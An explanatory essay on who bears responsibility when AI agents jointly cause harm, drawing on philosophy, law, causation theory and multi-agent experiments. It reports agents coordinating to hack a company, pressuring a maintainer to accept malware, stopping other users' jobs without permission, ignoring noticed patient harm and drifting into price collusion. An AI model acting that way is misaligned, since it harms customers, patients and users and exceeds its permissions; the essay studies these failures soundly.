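# Assigning responsibility when AI agents cause harm together and none breaks a rule

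## What does it mean to assign responsibility when nobody broke a rule?

AI agents that act at the same time, or pass work to one another, can cause harm together even though each stays within its own limits. This is a collective harm. Assigning responsibility for it means determining who caused it, who should have acted differently, who has to pay, and who has to prevent it from happening again. Philosophers, lawyers and accident investigators were working on the same questions for human groups long before AI agents existed.

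In a simple example, three agents, A, B and C, send work to a shared system that can serve 60 units at a time. Each agent has a limit of 50. A sends 50, B sends 30 and C sends 20, so all three stay within their limits, but the total is 100 and 40 units go unserved. An inspector who compared each agent's log with its limit would find no violation.

The limits themselves look worse, because three limits of 50 permit a total of 150, two and a half times what the system can serve. Whoever set them may therefore also be responsible. That person has a decent defence, because operators of large computer systems deliberately set limits that add up to more than the system can serve. Google's *Handling Overload*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running reliable services, gives the example of a service with 10,000 processors. Its owner allows Gmail to use up to 4,000 of them, Calendar 4,000,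 Android 3,000 and Google+ 2,000. That makes 13,000 before counting the smaller customers, and the owner relies on their not all reaching their limits at once. Limits of 20 each would guarantee that A, B and C stayed within 60, but would leave 40 units idle whenever only one of them had work to do. Whether it was reasonable to risk higher limits depends on what the person who set them knew.

### AI agents and the parties behind them

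*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys 30 widely used AI agents, each of which had to meet four criteria. An agent had to do most of a task without constant input from its user. It had to pursue a broad goal by breaking it into steps, making at least three tool calls on its own along the way (a tool call is a request to another program, for example to search a database or place an order). It had to be able to change things on a computer, and it had to handle loosely worded instructions across a range of tasks.

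Several parties are usually involved in making and using one agent. A model developer trains the language model. Another company may build the agent around that model, adding instructions and connections to other software. A deployer uses the agent in its business, a user gives it tasks, and tool providers run the databases, browsers and payment services that the agent calls. Most of the 30 agents in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and many of the companies selling them did not train those models. HubSpot's Breeze, for instance, lets a business make its own agents by filling in templates, and these agents run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot cannot anticipate every way a business will use these agents, and the business cannot inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues conclude that in arrangements like this "no single entity bears clear responsibility".

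### Four senses of responsibility

Part of the trouble is that the word "responsible" does four jobs.

- Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not the contribution was wrong.
- Blame is a judgement that an agent should have acted otherwise, given what it knew and could do.
- Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or repair it.
- The duty to prevent a recurrence is the job of changing things so that the harm does not happen again.

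Philosophers have a concept similar to the fourth, called "remedial responsibility". *Pharmaceutical Pollution from Human Use and the Polluter Pays Principle*, an article about drug residues in water, describes it as a burden on particular actors to help put a bad situation right. Someone can be given that burden because they were at fault, but also because they contributed to the problem, belong to the same community, or are able to help.

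In the shared-capacity example, all four kinds of responsibility can fall on different parties. Suppose that three firms deploy A, B and C, and a fourth runs the shared system. The three agents are causally responsible, since their loads make up the 100 units, but they are not to blame, because none of them could see the others' loads. Blame may well fall on an engineer at the fourth firm who set the limits knowing that all three agents start work at nine o'clock. The fourth firm's contract promises the other three uninterrupted service, so it owes them compensation whether or not its engineer was at fault. The duty to prevent a recurrence goes to a capacity manager whom the firm hires a week later and who had no part in the overload.

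A small change in the facts changes who is to blame. Suppose C goes last, and the system warns it that demand is already 20 units over capacity. C's work could wait until the evening, but C sends its 20 units anyway. C is still the smallest contributor and well within its limit of 50, yet it is now the one of the three that should have acted otherwise. So an agent can be to blame even if nobody broke a rule. The rule may have been a poor guide to what the agent should have done with the information it had.

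Whether blaming software accomplishes anything is a separate question. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) discusses an agent whose job is to rescue a failed physics simulation on a large shared computer. A scientist doing that job would be careful from the start because a bad outcome could damage their future. When an agent fails, the people around it are the ones who respond. Blaming C therefore means judging its conduct and relying on somebody else to act on that judgement, perhaps the developer who could have built it to heed warnings, or the deployer who could have told it which work was urgent.

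### How separate actions add up to one harm

Causal responsibility is harder to assign than it looks because it depends on how the separate actions combine. In the shared-capacity example, nobody is harmed until the total passes 60 units, and every unit beyond that goes unserved. Other systems fail more abruptly. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes how one overloaded server can fail and push its load onto the rest, which makes them more likely to fail too. Four servers that can each handle 30 units can carry a load of 100, at 25 each. If one fails, the other three face more than 33 each and the whole service goes down. The last request to arrive before such a collapse may have been no larger than the earlier ones, so its timing alone is a weak reason to attribute the collapse to it.

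Small contributions can also accumulate with no obvious threshold. Medicine residues build up in rivers and lakes through the combined actions of drug producers, health professionals, patients and treatment plant operators. Climate change happens the same way on a far larger scale. Vogel (2015), in *Responsibility in the Commons*, recounts the philosopher Dale Jamieson's 1992 argument that our ordinary idea of responsibility starts from one individual whose action harms another nearby, and that this model "collapses" when people apply it to global environmental problems.

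Sometimes the harm comes from how harmless parts combine, and the amounts hardly matter. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns that an attacker can split an illicit project into innocent-looking sub-tasks. An agent that screens only its own sub-task may find nothing to refuse, since the harmful purpose often shows only once somebody combines the results. The same kind of harm can happen without an attacker. One agent might publish a hospital's admission dates with the names removed while another publishes a digest of local accident reports, and a reader with both could identify some of the patients.

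The remaining structure is overdetermination, in which more causes are present than the harm needed. If A, B and C had each sent 40 units, for a total of 120, each deployer could truthfully say that the system would have been over capacity even without its agent. If that excuse works for one, it works for all three, and the result is a responsibility gap, meaning a bad outcome for which no individual is responsible under a given test. Real cases mix these structures. The original example is a threshold case with some overdetermination, since without C the load would still have been 80.

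### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the general difficulty "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), and writers on AI agents still use the term. So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a government does that it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. People usually hold either the person at the top or the group responsible. Thompson thought both answers distorted the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask whether each person's conduct helped cause the outcome and whether it was voluntary.

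In a later article, *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) points out that finding someone responsible depends largely on how one describes the outcome. There may be no one to name as the cause of the environmental damage from a huge oil spill, even if several people skipped the usual safety precautions when drilling the well. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it looks, because certain patterns of fault are common enough that a competent official should expect them. Both points apply to the shared-capacity example. It is hard to say who caused the 40 units of unmet demand, but much easier to say who should have checked whether the limits could add up to more than 60 and planned for a busy morning. That person can be responsible without having foreseen which morning would be busy.

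Thompson admits that even after an inquiry has given every individual a fair share of the blame, the harm can still exceed the sum of their faults. Thompson therefore proposes "prospective design responsibility", which means investigating the failure, separating individual mistakes from defects in the organisation, and then appointing named people to monitor the structure and fix it. Those people can be asked to answer for it if the same failure happens again.

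An investigation still needs to establish who did what, even if nobody wants to punish anyone. Thompson cites the commission on the September 2001 attacks in the United States as a cautionary case. The commission chose not to assign individual blame, and its report stated that "information was not shared", which is little help in deciding which office to redesign. One of its chairs later explained that a list of bad actors would have caused the commission to break up.

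### What AI agents change

Ministries and oil companies had the problem of many hands before AI agents existed. AI agents differ partly in their speed. A civil servant can question a memo before acting on it, and the delay gives other people a chance to notice a problem. Some agents give people no such chance. Staufer and colleagues found that two of the five browser agents in their index gave users no way to step in once a task had begun, and that four of the 30 agents ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them.

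The number of agents also matters, and not only because more agents produce more logs to read. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that developers may be unable to predict a group's harmful behaviour from what they know about each agent. They also note that many agents may be copies of a single model. If so, generous limits are a riskier bet, because copies may react to the same event in the same way at the same moment, whereas human customers would have varied in how and when they reacted.

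A ministry's chain of command is drawn up beforehand, but AI agents can also delegate at run time. An orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among other agents, can create a new chain for every job, and those agents may delegate further. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) attributes the weakness of this arrangement to a split between authority and knowledge. The orchestrator is nominally in charge but has little view of how a sub-agent reached its result, while the sub-agent controls the action but lacks the wider context. Tomašev and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect the user at the top to audit a sub-agent many steps down. They propose points in the chain at which an agent must either accept liability for everything below it or stop and ask the human for new authority. They acknowledge that asking the human risks creating a "moral crumple zone", in which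 a person with no real control is there mainly to absorb the liability.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) goes much further. It offers a proof, within a formal model, that once agents pass a certain level of autonomy, there may be no identifiable party who was involved enough and knew enough to bear responsibility for an outcome. In one of its examples, a group of agents reallocates a hospital's ventilators and overrides the doctors' protocol. But the proof doesn't establish how closely any given hospital resembles the model. Thompson's narrower descriptions are also still somewhat useful here, because even if nobody is responsible for the particular allocation, somebody gave the agents the power to override the protocol.

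Spread ownership seems to me the hardest of these changes to absorb, because Thompson's remedy assumes an organisation that can appoint an overseer.

Agents that interact on a shared system may belong to companies with no common management. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* raises the same worry about automated cars, whose parts and software come from networks of firms with no clear hierarchy.

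Regulators have tried to deal with this by giving each party a role. The European Union's AI Act distinguishes the provider of a model, the provider of a system built on it, and the deployer. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, object that the companies behind an agent's tools often fit none of these roles, which leaves their duties mostly to contracts. They add that when agents from different companies interact, no single company can gather all the information needed to manage the risk. Singapore's framework for AI agents also relies on agreements between companies. According to the law firm CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, it advises organisations to agree with outside parties, such as model developers, on how to divide risks and obligations.

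Contracts can work where the parties already deal with one another. In the shared-capacity example, each of the three firms has an agreement with the fourth, and the fourth firm can lower the limits or buy more capacity. If A, B and C had crowded a public website whose owner had never heard of their deployers, there would be no agreement to amend, and the owner could do little except block them.

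## Do AI agents that each behave acceptably cause harm together?

In experiments, groups of AI agents have caused harm together, mostly without any agent breaking an explicit rule. They have built a medical tool that missed most of the sick patients, let jobs expire while a server stood idle, and charged customers more than they would have paid in a competitive market. It is less clear whether every agent behaved acceptably, because in several of these experiments some agents noticed the problem and carried on.

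Real incidents provide little evidence about harm caused by agents that each behave acceptably. In all three prominent incidents that Anderson discusses in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, somebody did something plainly wrong. OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company, Anthropic agents pressed a software maintainer to accept malware, and human hackers split a campaign among agents to get around safeguards. The 2010 Flash Crash on the US stock market is closer to harm without individual wrongdoing, and researchers have also simulated market crashes, but the most detailed measurements come from experiments on teams, shared resources and prices.

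### A team that builds a sepsis classifier

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model in *Aligning AI Teams*. Each agent or team had to write a program that reads the records of intensive-care patients and decides whom to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case of sepsis is fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

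No program can meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. Keeping the average within $1,000 means treating at most 14 people, so the program would miss half of the sepsis cases even if everyone it treated had sepsis. The experiment therefore measures which goal the agents give up, and by how much.

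In the ordinary team, a manager agent divided the program into eight modules and gave each to a different coder agent. The coders shared a workspace but could not message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model and scored safety as the share of sepsis cases the finished program caught. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models they used, the team scored about 59 percentage points below a single agent, which means it missed 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

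These are averages, so a single run can be misleading. The task comes from an earlier study by Shen and colleagues. According to Anthropic's summary of that study, the sepsis results of teams and single agents overlapped, although some teams went further towards cutting costs than any single agent did.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for somebody else. An agent coding one module has little reason to run the whole program on real records, so it may never see the program fail. If it does, it may treat the repair as another agent's job. To measure this, the researchers had a language model read every transcript and mark whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients, tried to fix it, passed the job to someone else or explained the harm away. Across the five models,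 an agent noticed the harm in only about 27% of ordinary team runs. Mythos Preview teams tested the program and noticed harm less often than single agents did, and were less likely to attempt a fix once they had noticed.

The researchers then checked how much of the gap these behaviours could explain. Across 1,054 runs with all five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than an ordinary team. After they adjusted for whether any agent had tested, noticed a problem and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points, so the three behaviours account for 84% of the gap. This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility, but not proof. The researchers assigned team structures at random but left testing to the agents, so the runs with more testing may have differed in other ways.

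Reviews by other coders, dedicated reviewers or the manager did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Neither did telling every coder to take responsibility for safety. Teams did better when the manager appointed a coder as safety lead, with permission to change any file, or when the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The table gives the extra percentage points of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team, for the three models with the largest gaps.

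| Arrangement | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 59 | 36 | 35 |
| Team with group chat | 54 | 16 | −3 |
| Team with safety document | 54 | 16 | 7 |
| Team with safety lead | 79 | 23 | 38 |
| Team with both document and lead | 84 | 29 | 36 |

Only the combination worked reliably across models. The document barely changed how often agents tested or noticed harm, and seems to have helped by making each module more cautious. The ordinary Mythos Preview team caught at most 16% of cases, since a gain of 84 points can't bring the total above 100%. By the same arithmetic, the single agent caught at most about 75%, so it was much safer than the team but still well short of the goal.

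A coder has a good excuse if it wrote a sound module and never saw the finished program run. Its excuse is weaker if it watched the program send sick patients home and said nothing, much like C's in the shared-capacity example when the system has warned it of the overload. Srinivasan and colleagues are fairly sympathetic to such agents, because developers train them to follow instructions closely and an agent that goes beyond its assignment can also do damage. The manager is harder to excuse because it knew both goals and decided who would do what.

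### News and consulting

The same researchers found smaller gaps, with a weaker explanation, when agents built a news recommender. The program had to pick 50 articles from a set of 45 genuine ones and 45 containing misinformation. The agents were to keep misinformation to 5% of the list and attract at least five million views. Neither goal was possible with a full list. At least five of the 50 articles, or 10%, had to be misinformation. The most popular possible list would have drawn only 4.3 million views, and 72% of it would have been misinformation.

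Mythos Preview teams scored 3 points below a single agent on this task, while the other four models' teams scored 12 to 17 points below. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on sepsis but the smallest here, so a company could not have predicted one result from the other. Agents noticed harm in 7% of ordinary team runs. Testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 16% of the gap, a share that was not statistically significant. The safety lead and the document together still brought most teams to within a few points of a single agent, although Opus 4.6 teams remained 8 points behind.

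In the consulting task, teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote proposals for ten clients, whose requests ranged from managing waste at a car plant to getting around sanctions. A language model graded the ethics of each proposal from 1 to 7. Opus 4.1 teams scored clearly below a single consultant, but adding an independent ethics lead raised their scores above the single consultant's. Opus 4.7 teams scored 0.81 to 0.95 points below a single consultant when the instructions put business first, and the gaps were smaller for the other models. These proposals are weak evidence about harm caused by blameless agents, because an agent that helps a client evade sanctions has done something wrong by itself.

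The study used only Anthropic models, and the researchers deliberately chose conflicting goals. The results strongly support testing a team of agents as a whole before using it, but they don't reliably show how often deployed teams fail, because a hospital could test the finished program or set achievable goals.

### Agents that serve different people

The sepsis agents had a common task. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each work for a different user but draw on the same resource. It compared teams of such agents with a coordinator, a single agent that serves every user, across 77 scenarios in four settings.

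One setting resembles the shared-capacity example. Each of 4 to 16 researchers has an agent, and all the agents run jobs overnight on one shared budget of tokens, the units in which companies meter language model use. In one scenario the jobs need 288 million tokens and the budget is 100 million. The score is the value of the finished jobs as a percentage of the best possible result. With the model Opus 5, a coordinator scored 64%, a team whose agents could message one another scored 30%, and a team that could not communicate scored 7%. With Sonnet 5, the corresponding scores were 32%, 12% and 2%.

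Agents in larger teams left more of the work to others. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents did some work, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. Teams also used tokens on jobs they never finished. Adding a lead agent improved the results at every team size, and a lead that ranked jobs by value did better than the coordinator in teams of four and eight.

Some of the agents were plainly at fault. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, although runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Opus 5 agents never interfered with another user's work, but their teams still achieved less than half of what the coordinator did, which makes them the better example of harm without misconduct.

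Politeness also did harm in a simulated clinic with a full calendar, where an agent could fit in an urgent patient only by moving a routine appointment. When the facts about a patient's urgency arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70% of cases and the coordinator in 85%. For GPT-5.6-sol the figures were 57% and 93%. Opus 5 agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. In 80% of the cases they missed, some agent had all the facts by the end, so lack of information was seldom the whole reason. When agents were told to insist on a same-day visit, act on what other callers told them and book before ending the call, Opus 5 teams' success across all scenarios rose from 71% to 95%. Much of the failure may therefore have come from unclear priorities.

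The most innocent failures came in group food orders and bookings. One user would ask for something particular, such as only a side dish, and that user's agent nearly always passed the request on in time to the agent placing the order. But the platform let an agent place the order before reading its messages, and the ordering agent had seen the request in only 47% to 67% of completed orders. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders and blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% of reruns without that change. Whoever designed the messaging could have prevented many of these failures. Still, agents overrode somebody's request in about two thirds to three quarters of runs, and Claude agents made unsupported claims about people in more than half, so it is hard to call all the agents blameless.

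Paliskara and colleagues used language models to write the scenarios and to judge consent and false claims, and they did not check those judgements against human ones. They scored outcomes mechanically from the logs, so the gaps in outcomes between teams and coordinators are more trustworthy than the counts of misconduct.

### Correct information and idle capacity

A group can also fail when every agent acts sensibly on correct information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. Server A was down at first, then recovered and could handle six jobs a round. Server B could handle two. The official status report ran two rounds late, so it still listed A as unavailable after it had recovered.

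The researchers left nine jobs for the final round and showed all nine agents a record of a job that had just succeeded on server A. In that round, A could finish up to six jobs and server B up to two. Sending seven to A and two to B would therefore finish eight jobs, whereas sending all nine to A would finish six and leave B idle. Four of the five models sent all or nearly all valid requests to A and finished about six jobs on average. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured B and finished an average of 4.9.

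The nine agents received identical instructions and could not see one another's choices, so they could not tell which two of them should go to B. If each had chosen at random, picking A with the best possible probability of about 74%, the group would have averaged 7.4 jobs. To help the agents spread out, the researchers gave each one a number without explaining its purpose. Groups using GPT-6.1 Sol finished an average of 5.12 jobs when all nine agents had the same number and 7.25 when the numbers differed, even though the share of requests going to A hardly changed. Claude Haiku 5.5 kept sending everything to A and needed an explicit rule.

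The agents in this experiment are harder to blame than those in the others. An agent could perhaps have guessed that the others would crowd onto A, but if all nine had guessed this and switched to B, it could have served only two of them. Ezaki and colleagues saw something similar in earlier work on traffic, where agents warned about other drivers changed their plans in the same way and the congestion persisted.

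The harm is mild, though, and depends on the setting. With six jobs waiting, A could serve them all, and with one more round, the rejected jobs still finished. In a deployed system that retries rejected jobs, the only harm may be a delay.

### Prices that nobody agreed on

Pricing is different because the sellers gain from the harm. Each seller may lawfully choose its own price, yet customers can end up paying as much as they would to a cartel. Economists compare the prices firms charge with the competitive price, at which no firm could earn more by changing its own price alone, and the monopoly price, which would maximise the firms' combined profit.

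*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple learning programs could arrive at high prices without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, a method that tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of each one's long-term reward in each situation. They learned to answer a price cut with a period of low prices and then gradually return to high ones, though nobody had programmed them to do this.

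*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a four-firm version of the market that shows why a firm can profit by not undercutting its rivals. The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. When all four firms charge 2.05, each earns 0.20 per round. A firm that cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34 for one round, a gain of 0.14, and leaves its rivals with 0.08 each. If the rivals respond by charging the competitive price, every firm earns about 0.08. Two rounds of that cost the price-cutter about 0.24 in lost profit, more than the 0.14 it gained. A program can learn to keep its price high without understanding this, as long as its estimates come to reflect these profits.

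*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises a later study by Fish and colleagues, who tested whether language models would reach high prices without anyone instructing or intending them to. They put GPT-4 agents in the two-firm market and told them to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning coordination. Prices soon rose above the competitive level. Small changes in the instructions' wording affected how far prices rose, and the agents often expressed concern about price wars in their notes.

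Lee's own experiment gave the four firms inexpensive models from four providers, with reasoning off or at its minimum, and ran each combination 20 times. When all four firms used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. They captured 72% with Gemini and 24% with DeepSeek. With GPT they captured none, but customers fared even worse because prices drifted to an average of 2.62 and drove buyers away. A market with one firm of each kind captured about 2%, but a market of two Gemini and two Claude firms captured 92%, so mixing models does not reliably protect customers.

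Lee's agents also didn't behave much like a cartel that punishes members for undercutting. Once prices had settled, the Gemini and Claude agents cut their prices in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. They had started with high prices, lowered them for a while and then mostly stopped adjusting them.

How a firm sets up its agent also affects prices, and an inspector who read only the agent's instructions would miss this effect. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a harsher market in which customers buy from the cheapest seller. Most of the conventional learning programs they tested ended near the competitive price, sometimes after millions of rounds. Language models that saw the full history of their rivals' prices kept prices high. Models that received only summaries of their own results, and updated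 their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds, moved towards the competitive price. When the researchers changed one feature at a time, hiding the rival's price and summarising the history had the largest effects.

High prices can also be fragile. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that pairing a patient agent with one told to maximise immediate profit lowered the patient agent's price to $1.65, below the collusive benchmark of $1.80.

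These markets are small and artificial, with few sellers and no new entrants, but there is also evidence from markets with real customers. Lee cites Assad and colleagues (2024), who studied German petrol stations and found that where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. This makes the laboratory results hard to dismiss, though petrol-pricing software differs from a language model.

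Whether the agents are blameless depends partly on what one expects of a seller. Lee found the words "collude" or "collusion" in the notes of Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek agents in 21% to 34% of firm-rounds. Those words would interest an investigator if a human manager had written them, but a language model's stated reasons may not be the real cause of its choices. A firm that reads such notes and leaves the agent running has less excuse than one that had no reason for suspicion.

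### Why antitrust law needs an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. A seller who independently decides to match a rival's price does not normally break this law. Lee notes that because the law generally requires an agreement, it is unclear who should be liable when no human intended to collude.

Enforcement is easier when competitors share data or software. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that competing landlords supplied it with private data. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' current private data to set rents. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, targets pricing algorithms that several firms use, but its main prohibition still requires that they be used as part of an agreement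 or conspiracy. Either approach would be hard to apply to Lee's four firms, because they used different models, exchanged no private data and sent no messages.

Banning high prices outright would solve that problem but create others. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, says the software's defenders argue that it makes rents respond faster to the market, which can mean lower rents in a downturn. Instructing agents not to collude seems milder but may achieve little. Lee reports that in the two-firm markets studied in *Institutional AI* (2026), prohibiting collusion in the agents' instructions did not reduce it, but an external enforcement mechanism did.

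Even a court willing to hold someone liable would have to decide whom. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini always opened at 3.00 and tended to settle at the highest price, while its rivals charged a few cents less and took more of the sales. A rule aimed at whoever raised the price would apply to the firm using Gemini, even though the firm using DeepSeek usually made the most money.

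## Which agent made the difference?

In the shared-capacity example, only A made the difference to whether the system was overloaded, but all three agents affected how much work went unserved. Both answers come from the but-for test, which lawyers and philosophers usually try first. Under this test, an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Without A's 50 units, B and C would have sent 50 between them and the system would not have been overloaded. Without B the load would have been 70, and without C it would have been 80, so the system would still have been overloaded in either case.

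If we measure the harm by the amount of unmet demand, removing A cuts it from 40 units to none, removing B cuts it to 10, and removing C cuts it to 20. All three agents pass the test, with effects of 40, 30 and 20. These effects add up to 90, more than twice the harm, because they overlap. Removing A would prevent all 40 units of unmet demand, including those that removing B or C would prevent. An investigator therefore can't use these effects as the agents' shares of a bill. The Shapley value, which averages such effects, gives shares that add up to 40.

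Small changes in the description are enough to bring an agent in or let it out.

| What went wrong | But-for causes |
|---|---|
| Some work went unserved | A |
| More than 10 units went unserved | A and B |
| More than 20 units went unserved | A, B and C |

The right description depends on who was hurt and how. If the firm that runs the system owes its customers a penalty whenever any work goes unserved, A alone triggered the penalty. If the contract forgives the first 20 unserved units, the firm would have owed nothing without C, so C's deployer has as much to explain as A's.

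The test also needs a baseline, which is the behaviour we compare with what the agent actually did. "Without A" implies a baseline of zero units. Had A sent 20 units, an equal third of the capacity, the load would still have been 70. A passes the test only against a baseline of 10 units or fewer, which is a strict standard for an agent with a limit of 50.

### Causes that were not decisive

Under the but-for test, no agent counts as a cause in the overdetermined case, where each agent sends 40 units. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described a way to avoid this result, and from 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright developed it into the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. According to Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, most scholars consider Wright's analysis an improvement on Hart and Honoré's.

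To apply the test, an investigator looks for a set of conditions that actually held and together were enough to produce the outcome. An action is a cause if the set would no longer be enough without it. In the original example, A and B together send 80 units, which is enough for an overload, while neither is enough alone. A and C together send 70, which is also enough, so all three agents are causes. They are also all causes when each sends 40, even though any two of them would have caused the overload without the third.

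*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) uses Wright's own terms to explain how the two tests differ. The but-for test requires strong necessity, which means that the outcome depended on the action in the actual circumstances. NESS requires only weak necessity, so the action has to be necessary to one sufficient set, even if there were others. In a later version of the test, causation also passes along a chain, so an orchestrator that tells B and C to start work at nine is a cause of the overload through them.

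The test's weak point is the word "sufficient". *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) discusses Wright's case of Pamela, who drinks tea that Claire has poisoned and is then shot dead by David before the poison works. Poisoning the tea and drinking it look sufficient for death, which would make Claire a cause. Wright answers that the sufficient set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect, and she was not. Halpern objects that the poisoning and the drinking guarantee her death even without that condition, so the test needs a definition of sufficiency, which it lacks.

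The same thing can happen to software. Suppose that a server crashes whenever its load passes 60. A and B send their combined 80 units at nine o'clock and crash it, and C's jobs arrive a minute later, when the server is already down. The load from A and C would also have been enough to crash the server, so someone who applies NESS carelessly would count C as a cause of a crash that had already happened.

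### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl avoid the problem by requiring the investigator to write down a model first. The model lists the variables, the values each can take, and equations for how they affect one another. The overload needs only one equation, under which the system is overloaded if the three loads total more than 60. An action then counts as a cause if it meets three conditions.

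- The action and the outcome both actually happened.
- Some change to the action would have prevented the outcome, possibly while other variables are held at chosen values.
- The cause contains nothing superfluous. Dropping a lit cigarette can cause a fire, but dropping it and sneezing is not a separate cause.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding which values the investigator may choose. In Halpern and Pearl's standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test. Their original 2001 definition lets the investigator imagine that Billy did not throw, with some restrictions so that the same argument doesn't make Billy a cause too. After other researchers found counterexamples, *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) proposed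 a simpler rule that lets the investigator hold other variables only at their actual values. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If that fact is held fixed, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so Suzy is a cause and Billy is not.

In the crashed-server case, B is in Suzy's position and C is in Billy's. C's jobs never reached a working server. If we hold that fact fixed, removing B prevents the crash, while removing C changes nothing.

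The 2015 rule also gives a more informative answer than NESS for the original overload. A is a cause by itself, because removing it is enough to prevent the overload. Removing only B or only C is not enough, but removing both would bring the load down to 50, so they are a joint cause, and Halpern calls each of them part of a cause. An engineer could learn from this that the next overload can be prevented by restraining either A or both B and C.

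The NESS test and the Halpern–Pearl definition often agree. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, formalized the NESS test and proved that this version matches the Halpern–Pearl definition under conditions that held in every example Halpern and Pearl had used. When investigators disagree about a cause, they are more likely to be using different models than different definitions. Halpern takes from Wright a case in which one factory discharges 15 units of effluent, another discharges 13, and 14 are enough to cause injury. If the first factory has only an on-off switch, the second factory's discharge is not a cause, because it never determines whether the injury occurs. If the first could also have released 4 units, the second factory's 13 would have been decisive in that case, so its discharge is a cause. For AI agents, the corresponding question is whether an agent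 could have sent only part of its work, which its developer decided.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

A list of causes treats A, B and C alike even though A had far more control over the outcome. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern measure the difference by counting the fewest other things that would have to change before an agent became decisive. If that number is *k*, the agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1). An agent that is not a cause has a degree of zero. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every supporter is decisive and has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before any one supporter became decisive, so each has a degree of 1/6.

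A is decisive for the overload without any other change, so it scores 1. B becomes decisive if C sends nothing, because the load is then 80 with B and 50 without it. That takes one change, so B scores 1/2. C also scores 1/2, because it becomes decisive if B sends nothing.

These degrees add up to 2, so they can't serve as shares any more than the but-for effects could. They also don't measure the size of each contribution. Halpern points out that a voter with one vote can score 1/2 beside a voter with 1,000, provided the larger voter may split its votes, and calls the definition "admittedly" naive. In the shared-capacity example, suppose that every agent sends either its whole load or nothing. C would still score 1/2 if it had sent 11 units, but would score zero if it had sent 10, because the loads from A and C would then just fit together. Halpern suggests alternatives, such as weighting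 the voters or counting how many different changes would make a voter decisive, but does not settle on one. The measure is better suited to engineering, where Chockler and Halpern use it to assess how well a system tolerates faults. If a component has a degree of 1, changing it alone would change the outcome.

Their degree of blame accounts for what the agent believed by averaging its possible degrees of responsibility, weighted by how likely the agent thought each situation was. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle is loaded and nobody knows which, the person with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

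Suppose C believes that, out of every ten mornings, A and B are both idle on eight, only A is active on one, and both are active on one. If both are idle, C's 20 units do no harm. If only A is active, C is decisive and scores 1. If both are active, C scores 1/2. C's degree of blame for an overload is therefore 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2, or 0.15.

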